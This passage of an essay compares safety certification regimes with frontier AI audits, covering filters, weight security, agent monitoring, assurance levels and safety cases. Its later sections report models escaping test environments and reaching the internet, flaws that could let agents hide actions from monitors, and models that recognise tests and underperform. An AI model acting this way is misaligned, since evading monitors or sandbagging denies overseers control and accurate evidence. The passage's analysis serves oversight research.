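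The Global Biorisk Advisory Council, a division of the cleaning-industry association ISSA, launched its GBAC STAR programme that spring. The council calls the award "accreditation", although in ISO's vocabulary it is closer to certification. Applicants had to satisfy 20 elements, including several on cleaning and disinfection and others on risk assessment, staff training, protective equipment and emergency response. The award lasted a year.

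ISO took longer and produced a different kind of document, ISO/PAS 45005, which was published in December 2020 and gives general guidelines for working safely during the pandemic. It covers hygiene, masks, ventilation, working from home and mental health, and recommends that organisations keep track of changes in local infection rates and official advice. It contains only recommendations, but a certified company could use it within ISO 45001, the general standard for occupational health and safety, and some certification bodies offered to verify that clients followed it.

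By then scientists were increasingly concerned about airborne spread. In April 2021 CDC, the US public health agency, estimated that a single contact with a contaminated surface generally carried a less than 1 in 10,000 chance of infection. It also advised that ordinary cleaning was enough in most situations, and that disinfection was mainly needed where an infected person had recently been. The following month it gave inhalation more emphasis when explaining how the virus spreads.

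A hotel that obtained its GBAC STAR award in July 2020 would have held it until July 2021, three months after CDC's announcement. If its written procedures called for disinfecting every lift button each hour, its staff would have had to keep doing so until the hotel rewrote them. The programme's risk-assessment elements gave the hotel a reason to rewrite them and spend the money on ventilation instead. However, the organisation behind the award represented the cleaning industry, so it had little commercial incentive to play down disinfection. This doesn't show that the council resisted the new evidence, but an independent body would have inspired more confidence.

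ISO's document was a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue quickly because it needs less agreement than a full standard. It is valid for up to three years, and ISO can extend it once, for up to three more. After that, ISO must turn it into another kind of document or withdraw it. In 2023 ISO published ISO 45006, guidance on managing infectious diseases in general. An expiry date prevents an emergency document from remaining in effect indefinitely, but it comes far too late to correct a precaution that health officials abandon within months.

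### Did ISO 22301 certificates help in the pandemic?

No published study appears to have compared the measured performance of organisations with and without business-continuity certificates during the pandemic. Certified organisations might have been expected to cope better because they had already planned for disruption.

Surveys of continuity managers are a poor substitute for measuring performance, because a manager who says that certification left the company well prepared is giving an opinion, often about their own work. Useful measures would include the number of days a service was unavailable, the share of orders delivered late and the number of staff infected at work.

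Even with good measurements, differences between industries could produce a misleading result. Suppose that 95% of firms whose staff can work from home stay open, compared with 45% of firms whose staff cannot, and that certification makes no difference to either group. If certificates are more common among banks and software companies, certified firms will still look much better:

| | Share whose staff can work from home | Share that stay open |
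|---|---|---|
| Certified firms | 90% | 90% |
| Uncertified firms | 30% | 60% |

The 30-point gap comes entirely from the kinds of work the firms do. A fair study would compare firms in the same industry. It would also score safety separately, because a meat plant that stayed open throughout an outbreak might have protected its workers better by closing for two weeks.

### Certifying a precaution or a duty to learn

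A certifier can require a fixed precaution, such as disinfecting lift buttons every hour, or a learning process, such as reviewing the evidence every month and changing the precautions when necessary. The fixed precaution is easier to audit. Staff also know what to do on the first day, when there may be no time to evaluate research. A certifier can also require organisations to follow the current version of guidance that somebody else maintains.

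| Requirement | What an auditor checks | What happens when the evidence changes |
|---|---|---|
| Disinfect lift buttons every hour | Cleaning logs | The hotel conforms by continuing, and an improvement can be a nonconformity |
| Review the evidence monthly and update precautions | Dated reviews, reasons and changes | The hotel must respond, but may respond badly |
| Follow current official guidance | The latest guidance beside the hotel's procedures | The hotel changes when the authority does |

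CENARIOS was mostly of the second kind. Its requirements did not set a safe concentration of nanotubes, which nobody could have justified in 2007, so new toxicology findings did not make the requirements obsolete. GBAC STAR mixed the first two kinds, and ISO/PAS 45005 recommended roughly a mix of the second and third.

An organisation can satisfy a duty to learn by holding every review on time, even if it changes nothing. An auditor can narrow this loophole by choosing an important finding and asking what the organisation decided in response. In April 2021, an auditor could have chosen CDC's estimate of the risk of catching COVID-19 from surfaces. A hotel that had never discussed the estimate would have had no decision to show. A hotel that had discussed it and kept disinfecting to reassure guests would have had a non-medical reason on record.

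Following official guidance has the opposite weakness, because authorities can be wrong or late. In March 2020 the World Health Organization told the public that COVID-19 was not airborne. A building manager who followed that advice would have had less reason to improve ventilation than one who read the research. But few hotels can evaluate research on aerosols, and a manager who trusted the wrong early study could have done worse than the authorities. PARTEC paid outside specialists to help evaluate research, which is partly why its system cost so much.

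The illustrative AI extension described earlier combines a lasting duty with a separate specification that somebody keeps up to date. The pandemic supports separating the two, since CDC could revise its advice far more quickly than ISO could revise a standard. It also shows that the body writing the specification needs to be accurate as well as quick.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

AI developers have a large advantage over PARTEC and the hotels because they can test a model thousands of times in a few days before releasing it, change a safeguard and test it again. The effects of long-term exposure to a nanoparticle take years to study, and nobody could test a hotel's precautions against COVID-19 before the virus existed.

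Unlike a nanotube, an AI model may recognise signs that it is being tested and respond more cautiously than it would in ordinary use, or perform below its ability. More tests of the same kind would then make the developer's measurements more precise without correcting the error. An auditor who checks only whether the developer reviewed its results on time would miss this problem, so a duty to learn for AI has to include looking for signs that the tests are misleading.

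The evidence on AI is also less public. PARTEC could follow toxicology research in scientific journals, and hotels could read official advice for free. Much of the evidence about dangerous AI capabilities comes from developers' own unpublished tests, so a developer can monitor every public source and still miss a failure that a rival found last month. CENARIOS passed information down the supply chain, from the maker of a particle to its users. AI developers would also need to share information with competitors, and certifying one company cannot make its competitors share theirs.

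AI developers also have less time to learn. A 2008 toxicity study was still relevant to nanotubes made in 2016, but an AI developer may replace its model within months, and the new model may have abilities the old one lacked.

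## Does certification reduce accidents?

There is almost no data on whether nanotechnology and pandemic certificates prevented harm. Researchers have more data on older standards, because many workplaces hold certificates for occupational safety, quality or environmental management, and governments collect injury and pollution figures from both certified and uncertified sites.

### Safer firms or safer practices

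A certified factory may have fewer injuries because certification improved it, or because well-run factories are more likely to apply. A buyer looking for a safe supplier can use the certificate in either case. But a regulator who requires certification will make dangerous factories safer only if certification changes how they operate.

The strongest evidence that certification reduces accidents comes from Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* They studied OHSAS 18001, an occupational health and safety management standard that became the basis for ISO 45001. They combined certification records for 1995 to 2016 from some of the largest certification bodies with US government data on injuries at individual workplaces. Workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones. They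 estimate that certification then reduced total cases by 20%, and cases that led to a job transfer or restricted work by 24%.

To isolate the effect of certification, researchers matched each certified workplace with a similar uncertified one and compared how the two changed over time. If a certified plant goes from ten cases a year to seven while its match goes from ten to nine, the method attributes two fewer cases to certification, rather than three. BSI's *Prioritizing people* (2022) reports roughly 300 certified workplaces and calls the result conclusive. BSI sells such certificates, and "conclusive" is too strong because matching removes only the differences that researchers can measure. If a new manager replaces the old machines and also applies for a certificate, the method will credit the certificate for injuries that the new machines prevented.

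By contrast, a Danish study found little evidence that certification reduces accidents. *Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues, 2024) compared 805 workplaces that adopted certified safety systems with 12,297 that did not, between 2010 and 2018. The adopters' risk of severe accidents was already 14% lower two years before certification, and it was 15% lower three years after. The study also found no fall in reportable accidents overall. The confidence interval for the 15% figure runs from 3% to 25%, so the study could have missed a modest improvement.

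Dyreborg and colleagues suggest that safer workplaces choose certification, or that workplaces improve while they prepare for it. In the second case certification deserves some credit, and whether a study finds an effect depends on when it starts counting. The figures below are invented:

| Accidents a year | Five years before | Two years before | Three years after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace that becomes certified | 10 | 8 | 8 |
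| Similar workplace that does not | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Measuring from five years before certification will show a 20% reduction, while measuring from two years before will show none. The choice of starting point could explain part of the disagreement between the American and Danish results. But two years is a long time to prepare for an audit (IBM obtained its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in under three months), so selection probably explains much of the Danish gap.

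Lo, Pagell and colleagues (2014), in *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance*, report a more encouraging result for complicated technologies. Among 211 listed US manufacturers, safety improved after certification, and it improved more in firms with complex, tightly coupled operations, where a fault in one part quickly spreads to others. Such firms plausibly gain more from procedures that catch faults early. However, certified firms also had unusually high growth in sales, productivity and profits. Some of the sales growth may have come from customers who prefer certified suppliers, but gains in so many areas could also mean that these firms were improving their management generally and that certification was one sign of it.

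ISO 9001 is a quality standard that was not written to prevent injuries, but its effect on them has been studied. In *Quality Management and Job Quality*, Levine and Toffel (2010) followed nearly 1,000 Californian companies to see how the standard affected employees. Companies that adopted it were much less likely to go out of business than matched companies that did not. Their injury rates fell slightly, but their total injury costs did not fall. A well-run quality system may therefore improve safety, though apparently only a little. This gives little reason to expect ISO/IEC 42001 to control catastrophic misuse, which its clauses never mention.

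### Pollution and chemical accidents

Environmental certification has a better record. *Covenants with weak swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) analysed more than 3,000 US facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act and found that those certified to ISO 14001, the environmental-management standard, reduced their emissions more than the others. *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, their companion study of about 3,700 facilities, found that certified sites also complied better with the law. Both results held after Potoski and Prakash accounted for each facility's earlier record and its decision to seek certification.

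Potoski and Prakash suspect that outside audits deter deliberate violations, while the management system catches violations caused by ignorance. Setting up the system and having an outsider audit it cost from $25,000 to over $100,000 per facility at the time, and a good reputation gives firms a reason to accept that cost. Potoski and Prakash acknowledge having no direct evidence for this explanation. If it is right, the effect depends partly on feedback. A plant can measure its emissions every day and quickly learn whether a new procedure works, but an AI developer can't learn whether a safeguard works by counting catastrophes from month to month.

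The US chemical industry has a longer and less favourable record. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and public trust in chemical companies fell. The industry's main trade association responded at the end of the decade with Responsible Care, a programme of more than 100 management practices that every member had to adopt. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it required companies to carry out certain activities but let them set their own targets. Companies assessed their own progress, and the association expelled no members for falling short in the programme's first decade.

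King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, studied 3,606 chemical facilities between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each facility's emissions by toxicity and compared them with the amount predicted from its size and line of business. Companies that polluted more than predicted were more likely to join Responsible Care, the industry's self-regulation program, but there was no evidence that members then improved faster than other companies. King and Lenox argue that the heavier polluters had the most to gain from joining, because they could learn basic techniques from cleaner members and, after an accident, cite their membership as evidence that they had not been negligent.

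Voluntary schemes can attract companies that perform better or worse than their peers. Safer workplaces sought OHSAS 18001, while dirtier companies joined Responsible Care. To judge a company by its participation in a scheme, a customer has to know what the scheme requires and which kinds of companies it attracts.

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 chemical plants between 1988 and 2001. Firms that joined Responsible Care may have differed from those that didn't, so they used regulatory pressure to cut pollution as a factor that should push firms to join without itself affecting accidents. By this method, Responsible Care prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a 69% reduction. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimate fell to 0.66 accidents, or roughly 15% from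 the same baseline.

The larger figure is right only if pressure over pollution does not itself affect accidents. A plant that replaces old valves to stop leaks may also prevent an explosion, and the method would then give Responsible Care too much credit. The smaller figure could be too low if members ran more hazardous processes than the matching accounted for. Both estimates suggest that the programme reduces accidents, but they differ too much for either to be quoted alone.

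In 2005 the association made independent certification compulsory for members. The change came close to testing what an outside auditor adds to a management system that companies have already adopted. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) compared members with other chemical facilities before and after the change. It used data on 1,136 facilities and found no statistically significant effect on accidents. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, a study of 821 plants, found no discernible average effect on emissions.

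Li, Khanna and Vidovic suggested in an earlier draft, *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (2014), that companies already had their own reasons to follow safety rules, which left auditors little to improve. They also thought the rest of the industry might have caught up with Responsible Care. Another explanation is that there were too few accidents to reveal an effect. The draft counts only accidents that employers had to report, meaning those that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital. There were 150 of these in 21,741 facility-years. At their average rate, member facilities would have had about 21 between 2005 and 2010. If certification had prevented a fifth of them, the total would have fallen by about four. That is less than the ordinary chance variation in a count of that size, so the study could easily have missed a worthwhile benefit.

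Responsible Care membership may also have changed how regulators behaved. Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, found that members had fewer planned government safety inspections, and that those inspections may have been more lenient. If a private scheme makes a plant safer while government inspections become less frequent or less strict, the accident figures will show only the net effect.

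### When the client chooses the auditor

An audit may be ineffective because the standard is flawed or because the auditor reports what the client wants to hear. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested the second possibility with a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required plants with a high potential for pollution to hire a private auditor, who measured their emissions and reported to the regulator. As in ISO certification, the plant chose and paid the auditor.

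The researchers worked with the regulator for two years from 2009 and randomly selected about half of 473 plants for a different arrangement. Those plants were randomly assigned auditors, who received a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers then repeated the measurements at a random sample of plants, which is called back-checking. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

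Under the usual arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine dust and soot). The back-checks found that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, which made a plant look compliant without looking suspiciously clean. Auditors under the new arrangement were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Firms that worked under both arrangements reported more truthfully under the new one but kept giving their other clients falsely favorable readings. These firms evidently knew how to measure pollution, so better training would not have solved the problem.

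Plants under the new arrangement also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, enough to move a typical plant from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd. The dirtiest plants accounted for most of the reduction, probably because the regulator was most likely to punish them once it had accurate readings.

The trial is the best evidence that payment by the client can corrupt an audit, but it tested several changes at once, so nobody can say how much each contributed. Audits paid for by the client may still be useful. The certifiers in the study by Viswanathan and colleagues were presumably paid by their clients, and injuries still fell.

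Some of the Gujarat reforms would be easy to copy for AI. There are few frontier developers, so a central fund could pay their certifiers and a public body could assign them, provided there were enough competent firms to choose from. Back-checks would be harder to copy because a second engineer can measure emissions from the same chimney, but there is no comparable measurement of whether a risk assessment is adequate. The auditor's report in Gujarat also went to a regulator that could close the plant, while an ISO auditor's report normally goes to the client. Honest findings might have much less effect if only the developer reads them.

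### A certified factory and a dam declared stable

On 11 September 2012 a fire at Ali Enterprises, a garment factory in Karachi, killed more than 250 people. About three weeks earlier, the Italian certifier RINA had certified the factory to SA8000, based on an audit by a Pakistani subcontractor. SA8000 is a standard for working conditions that covers health and safety, wages, child labour and the management system for handling these issues.

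Many workers died because they could not get out. The windows were barred, and survivors said exits were locked. In 2020 a Pakistani court convicted two men of starting the fire deliberately, so a better audit might not have prevented the fire. But an auditor could have seen the bars and counted the exits. The managers may have unlocked the doors for the visit, which is a good reason for unannounced inspections, but they are unlikely to have removed the bars.

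A technical inspection would probably have done better here. A fire engineer could have compared how long workers on each floor needed to leave with how fast smoke would spread. After the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed the following year, killing more than 1,100 people, clothing brands and unions set up a binding agreement under which engineers inspected factories and published their findings. For ordinary accidents, the systematic review *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* found engineering controls more effective than other approaches, particularly when they work without anyone at the workplace choosing to use them. For example, a door that always opens from the inside protects people even if the manager has ignored the safety policy.

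Having AI auditors spend less time on management and more on the models may not be enough, because technical assessments can also be wrong. On 25 January 2019, a dam holding back waste from an iron mine owned by Vale collapsed near Brumadinho, Brazil, killing 270 people. In 2018, the Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, the German company that certified Bühler PARTEC's nanotechnology system, had declared the dam stable.

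The engineers who made that declaration had assessed the structure itself. They calculated a factor of safety against liquefaction, in which solid waste suddenly flows like a liquid. At a factor of 1, the forces holding a dam up only just match those pushing it over. The engineers calculated 1.09 and accepted it as sufficient, although specialists advising Vale had recommended at least 1.3. Internal emails obtained by Brazilian investigators show that one of the engineers worried Vale would press them to sign. Prosecutors allege that another consultancy lost the work after it refused to declare the dam stable. TÜV SÜD denies legal responsibility for the disaster.

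More expertise might not have changed the outcome, because the engineers already had the calculation that should have worried them. They needed a limit fixed in advance and less reason to please Vale. Assigning auditors at random and paying them centrally directly addresses the pressure to please a client, both in dam inspections and in document reviews.

Even independent engineers could have been wrong. In December 2019, an expert panel commissioned by Vale's lawyers reported that the dam had failed without visible warning, and blamed slow movement inside it combined with heavy rain. In 2021, a research centre in Barcelona identified drilling on the dam as a likely trigger. These specialists had months to investigate and knew that the dam had collapsed, but they still disagreed about what set it off. Tests of dangerous AI capabilities are more like the dam calculation than like counting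 fire exits, because they also produce figures whose safe limit is in dispute.

Vale's canteen and offices at Brumadinho stood downstream of the dam, and many of the dead were there at lunchtime. A management auditor reviewing the emergency plan could have asked why the buildings were there without knowing any soil mechanics. Proposals for deeper AI audits would be weaker if they dropped such questions to make room for technical tests.

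### Years without a catastrophe

Most of the accidents in the injury studies are falls, cuts and strains, and a company can prevent many of these without making an explosion any less likely. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers. A review panel led by former US Secretary of State James Baker found that BP had taken its declining personal injury rate as a sign that its hazardous processes were under control. Similarly, an AI developer could halve its privacy complaints and service failures while its models became more useful for building weapons.

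There are too few catastrophes to test directly whether certification reduces them. Suppose each developer has the same yearly chance p of causing one. The chance of seeing none in n organisation-years (an organisation-year is one organisation operating for one year) is (1 − p)^n, the same formula that applies to a clean audit sample. If none are seen, the 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. For large n, this is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3.

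Twelve developers operating for five years give 60 organisation-years. If none of them causes a catastrophe in that time, the upper bound on the catastrophe rate is 3/60, or about 5% a year for each developer.

| Organisation-years with no catastrophe | Upper bound on the yearly rate | Time twelve developers would need |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | 5 years |
| 300 | 1% | 25 years |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 250 years |
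| 30,000 | 0.01% | 2,500 years |

The 5% is an upper bound, not an estimate, and the true rate could be far lower. But five years without a catastrophe can't rule out a 5% annual chance for each of the twelve, which would mean about a 45% chance of a catastrophe somewhere in the industry each year.

Showing that certification helps would take even longer. Even if it halved each developer's yearly risk from 1% to 0.5%, a study would need about 4,700 organisation-years with certification and as many without to detect the difference at the usual standards of evidence. With six certified and six uncertified developers, that study would take almost 800 years.

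These calculations also assume that the developers' risks are independent, which is doubtful. AI developers use similar training methods and much of the same software, and a technique that defeats one company's safeguards often works on another's. In the extreme case where a flaw affected either all twelve developers or none, their 60 organisation-years would amount to only five independent observations, and the upper bound for each developer would rise from 5% to 45%.

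The assumption of constant risk is weaker still. New models can do things that their predecessors could not, so a year without a catastrophe under an old model is little evidence about the next year's risk. If each developer's risk doubled every year, five years without a catastrophe would be compatible with a risk of about 0.8% per developer in the first year and 25% in the sixth. Better safeguards could instead make the risk fall, but the clean record would not show whether it was rising or falling.

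Near misses are more common than catastrophes, so they provide more data. In 2026, for example, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of tests and into other organisations' systems. If researchers knew that one such incident in 1,000 would lead to mass casualties, they could estimate the risk from a few years of reports. Nobody knows that fraction for AI, and it would probably change with each generation of models.

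## What evidence would show that the controls themselves work?

Catastrophes are too rare for their frequency to show whether a developer's safeguards work, so an assessor has to examine the safeguards directly. Documents can show that a procedure exists, and records can show that staff followed it. But someone has to try to defeat a safeguard to learn whether it would withstand a skilled attacker or an unreliable model.

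| Control | The procedure exists | Staff followed it | It withstands attack or failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal of weapons assistance | A policy on forbidden requests and a design for filters | Logs showing that the filters ran on the released model | Experts with enough time and access fail to get useful help |
| Protection of model weights | Access rules and limits on outgoing data | Access reviews and investigated alerts | A simulated theft fails, even with help from an insider |
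| Monitoring of internal agents | Rules on what to monitor and when to stop an agent | Response times and decisions for real alerts | The monitor catches planted misbehaviour that an agent tries to hide |

### Refusal of weapons assistance

An auditor can read a refusal policy in minutes, but needs longer to confirm that the released model runs with the safeguards the developer tested. The proposal *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) warns of "configuration drift". If a developer relaxes a filter or adds a tool after testing, the test results no longer describe the product, even though the model is the same.

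Suppose the filters are running as tested and block 99% of dangerous requests. An attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.99^100). If the developer closes an account after five blocked requests, the attacker has only a 5% chance with one account, but a 63% chance with 20. These figures overstate the danger, because one answer is rarely enough to build a weapon. Still, a tester has to attack the whole service, including its rules for opening and closing accounts.

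Testers also need time and a mix of skills. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI at first thought nobody could exploit them. After further analysis, its specialists in cybersecurity and AI agents combined the flaws into an attack that worked about half the time.

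OpenAI also worked with government testers on its safeguards against biological misuse. These safeguards are harder to test because nobody can build a weapon to see whether the model's answers would have worked, so experts have to judge the answers instead.

### Protection of model weights

An auditor of weight security can easily examine the wrong systems. Brundage and colleagues point out that a company may protect its public service well while leaving its training machines and weight storage exposed. They report that thieves have taken research-related intellectual property from at least two frontier AI companies. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without its filters, so a theft also defeats the refusal control.

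Some protections are easy to test. If the weights fill one terabyte and the machines that store them can send out at most 10 megabits a second, copying them over the network takes about nine days. An auditor can check the limit by sending a large dummy file and see whether anyone notices. The limit won't stop an engineer who can change it or a person who carries out a disk, so a simulated theft should include both.

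OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, and has teams of its strongest models continuously try to break out. A weakness that lets a model escape might also let its weights leak, so these attempts are useful evidence about both containment and weight security. They are also far more frequent than a yearly exercise with human attackers. However, a model that held back would make the barrier look stronger than it is, and OpenAI runs the tests itself.

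### Monitoring of internal agents

OpenAI has published more evidence about its monitoring of internal agents, which Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes. Classifiers inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) it produces and pass possible problems to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. If the alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The system adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

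Some evidence suggests that staff follow this procedure. In September 2026, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, a model in training used a network misconfiguration to reach the internet. The monitor flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. That is well within the targets, but it is only one alert, and OpenAI chose to publish it. An auditor would ask for every serious alert from the past quarter, particularly those that arrived at night.

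OpenAI also replayed the recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident through the expanded system. The system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their test environment, and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI expanded the system after the incident, when it already knew what the system had to catch. Agents in a recording also can't change their behaviour to avoid a monitor.

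Outside testers provided stronger but less favourable evidence. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research, two safety nonprofits, found several new vulnerabilities in the summer of 2026. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its working safeguards, but the testers had not verified the fixes, which would require attacking the patched system.

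OpenAI has built a control that can stop a research job from producing further output within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to the Chinese technology site IT Home (2026). The control is part of the systems that run the models, so it doesn't depend on each research team adding its own off switch. An auditor could choose a running job at random and time the shutdown.

### Four levels of assurance

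An assessor's conclusions depend heavily on how much the company lets them see. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | Duration | Access | Scope | What the auditor could still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with some filters on or off; a few internal documents | One system and the decisions about it | Gaps between documents and practice; abilities that are hard to draw out; concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
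| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some model internals, sample logs, safety cases, decision records and staff interviews | One or more systems, and company practices | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, training data and relevant staff, with continuous monitoring | Any company activity | Extremely sophisticated deception; compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year |
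| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The same, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | The whole company, on the assumption that it may cheat | Evasion methods that nobody has foreseen | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, auditors largely take the company's statements at face value. After three weeks, they might report finding no evidence that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, they rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves, for instance by repeating a sample of the company's tests and confirming that staff followed the release procedure. Audits at both levels can catch mistakes but are less likely to catch deliberate deception. An AAL-4 audit would be strong enough to verify an agreement between rival states.

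An AAL-1 audit could produce useful evidence about refusals, since the auditor can attack the model with its filters on and off. It would reveal much less about stolen weights or internal agents, because it covers a single system. A developer needs at least AAL-2 for those. A management-system audit doesn't correspond exactly to any of the levels. It can cover practices across a company, as AAL-2 does, but it often lasts only days and normally involves no attacks on the model.

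Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. That group might include any company that had produced a system within the past year that was no more than three months behind the state of the art. In January 2026, they considered AAL-3 and AAL-4 infeasible, but thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if investment began soon. Several co-authors work for organisations that assess AI developers, including METR and Apollo Research, so they stand to benefit from demand for audits. But the proposal would also restrict those organisations, for example by strictly separating audits from consulting.

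### Too few standards and auditors

Standards for such audits are at an early stage. Brundage and colleagues found that outside assessors usually work under confidential, individually negotiated contracts, and that most get only the access an ordinary user has. Assessors tend to do one-off studies of models and give much less attention to safeguards and management. One early standard for evaluators, AEF-1, requires them to disclose conflicts of interest and bars payment that depends on the results. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027.

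Auditors are also scarce. A full audit needs experts in AI evaluation, security, governance and each hazard, and many of the people who understand frontier models own shares in the companies that make them. In other fields, a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of an audit firm's fees can threaten its independence. A firm whose only clients were five frontier developers paying equal fees would get 20% of its fees from each. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor could hire specialists as subcontractors. They also call for an accreditation programme and a body to oversee the auditors, like the one that supervises auditors of listed US companies.

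AI can make up for some of the shortage, but it makes errors too. The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident spent six days on site and had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that one of them said the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but the investigators' report also acknowledged that the agents had significantly worse judgement than human researchers.

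### Who decides whether the evidence is enough?

*Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the industry's Frontier Model Forum, takes a more modest view of outside assessment, describing it as a complement to a developer's internal safety work and never a replacement. An outsider can confirm the developer's tests, challenge its conclusions with different methods, or add expertise the developer lacks. The Forum suggests that confirmation alone may be enough for models far from a dangerous threshold. It defers the question of how these roles relate to existing standards for verification and accreditation.

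Several instruments could fill these roles, and each gives the final judgement to someone different:

| Instrument | What the assessor does | Who judges sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluation | Tests a model or safeguard | Usually the developer |
| Verification under ISO/IEC 17029 | Checks a company's claim against evidence | The verifier judges whether the claim is true, and the reader judges whether it is enough |
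| Product certification under ISO/IEC 17065 | Compares a product with a scheme's requirements | The scheme's owner sets the requirements, and the certifier decides whether the product meets them |
| Reviewed safety case | Looks for gaps in the developer's whole argument | The reviewer judges the argument, and whoever authorises release accepts the remaining risk |
| Management-system certification | Audits how the company works | The company sets its risk limits, and the certifier judges whether it meets the standard |

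Outside evaluation gives the most direct evidence, but the results may not hold in other conditions. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), which also covers the evaluators' conflicts of interest, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is very difficult to make sure results apply much beyond the test settings. An evaluator may find that a filter stops 95% of attacks, but the developer normally decides whether that is good enough for release.

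ISO/IEC 17029 sets the rules for verifiers. They can use logs to check whether a filter ran on every public model, but a claim that the filter "blocks 95% of dangerous requests" is harder to verify because the percentage depends on which requests count as dangerous. If the developer tested the filter on a set of easy requests, the claim could be true but misleading. A verification programme could set the definitions and test methods in advance, but there appears to be no accredited programme of this kind for catastrophic AI risk.

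Product certification under ISO/IEC 17065 would give the developer less control over the requirements, because a separate scheme sets them. It suits stable components, such as a device that stores the encryption keys for a model's weights. Certifying a whole model would require a pass mark that nobody can yet justify, and the certifier might have to reassess the model after every important update. Certified components can also combine into an unsafe system. For example, an employee with permission to use the keys could still take the weights even if the device works as certified.

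### Safety cases

A safety case combines the evidence for all these components in one argument. Safety-critical industries used such arguments long before AI developers did, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. In that paper, "safe enough" means not posing unacceptable risk, so somebody still has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

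In late September 2026, OpenAI described how it would make a safety case for training a new model. Mowshowitz thought this would be far better than current practice if OpenAI fully implemented it, but he was not sure it would be enough. By 18 November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and said its new requirements were slowing its releases. OpenAI's own staff and committees decide whether a case is good enough.

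Apollo Research, one of OpenAI's outside assessors, has agreed to examine four claims that show how such an argument fits together. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes them:

1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developer's controls.
2. Strong tests do not provoke subversion.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

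The claims depend on one another. OpenAI can support the third claim by searching its records for sabotage attempts and finding none, but that result is informative only if the fourth claim is true, because a model that can plan sabotage without leaving detectable reasoning could evade the search. A reviewer who assessed each claim separately could accept all the evidence and miss this dependence. The second claim has a similar weakness, because a model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test.

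### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with access like an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match Anthropic's commitment. Two months later, both companies had made a start:

| Company and evaluator | Work agreed or announced | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
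| Anthropic, METR | Six researchers assess the company's risks, incidents and practices | A small team for a whole company |
| Anthropic, Accenture | An embedded evaluation led by Faculty, its AI business | Anthropic pays Accenture and runs a joint business group with it |
| OpenAI, Apollo Research | Six people spend four months studying whether models could covertly work against their developers | OpenAI approves in advance which staff they can interview |
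| OpenAI, METR | A study of misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| OpenAI, Transluce | A six-week study of the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | No public results about models used only inside the company |
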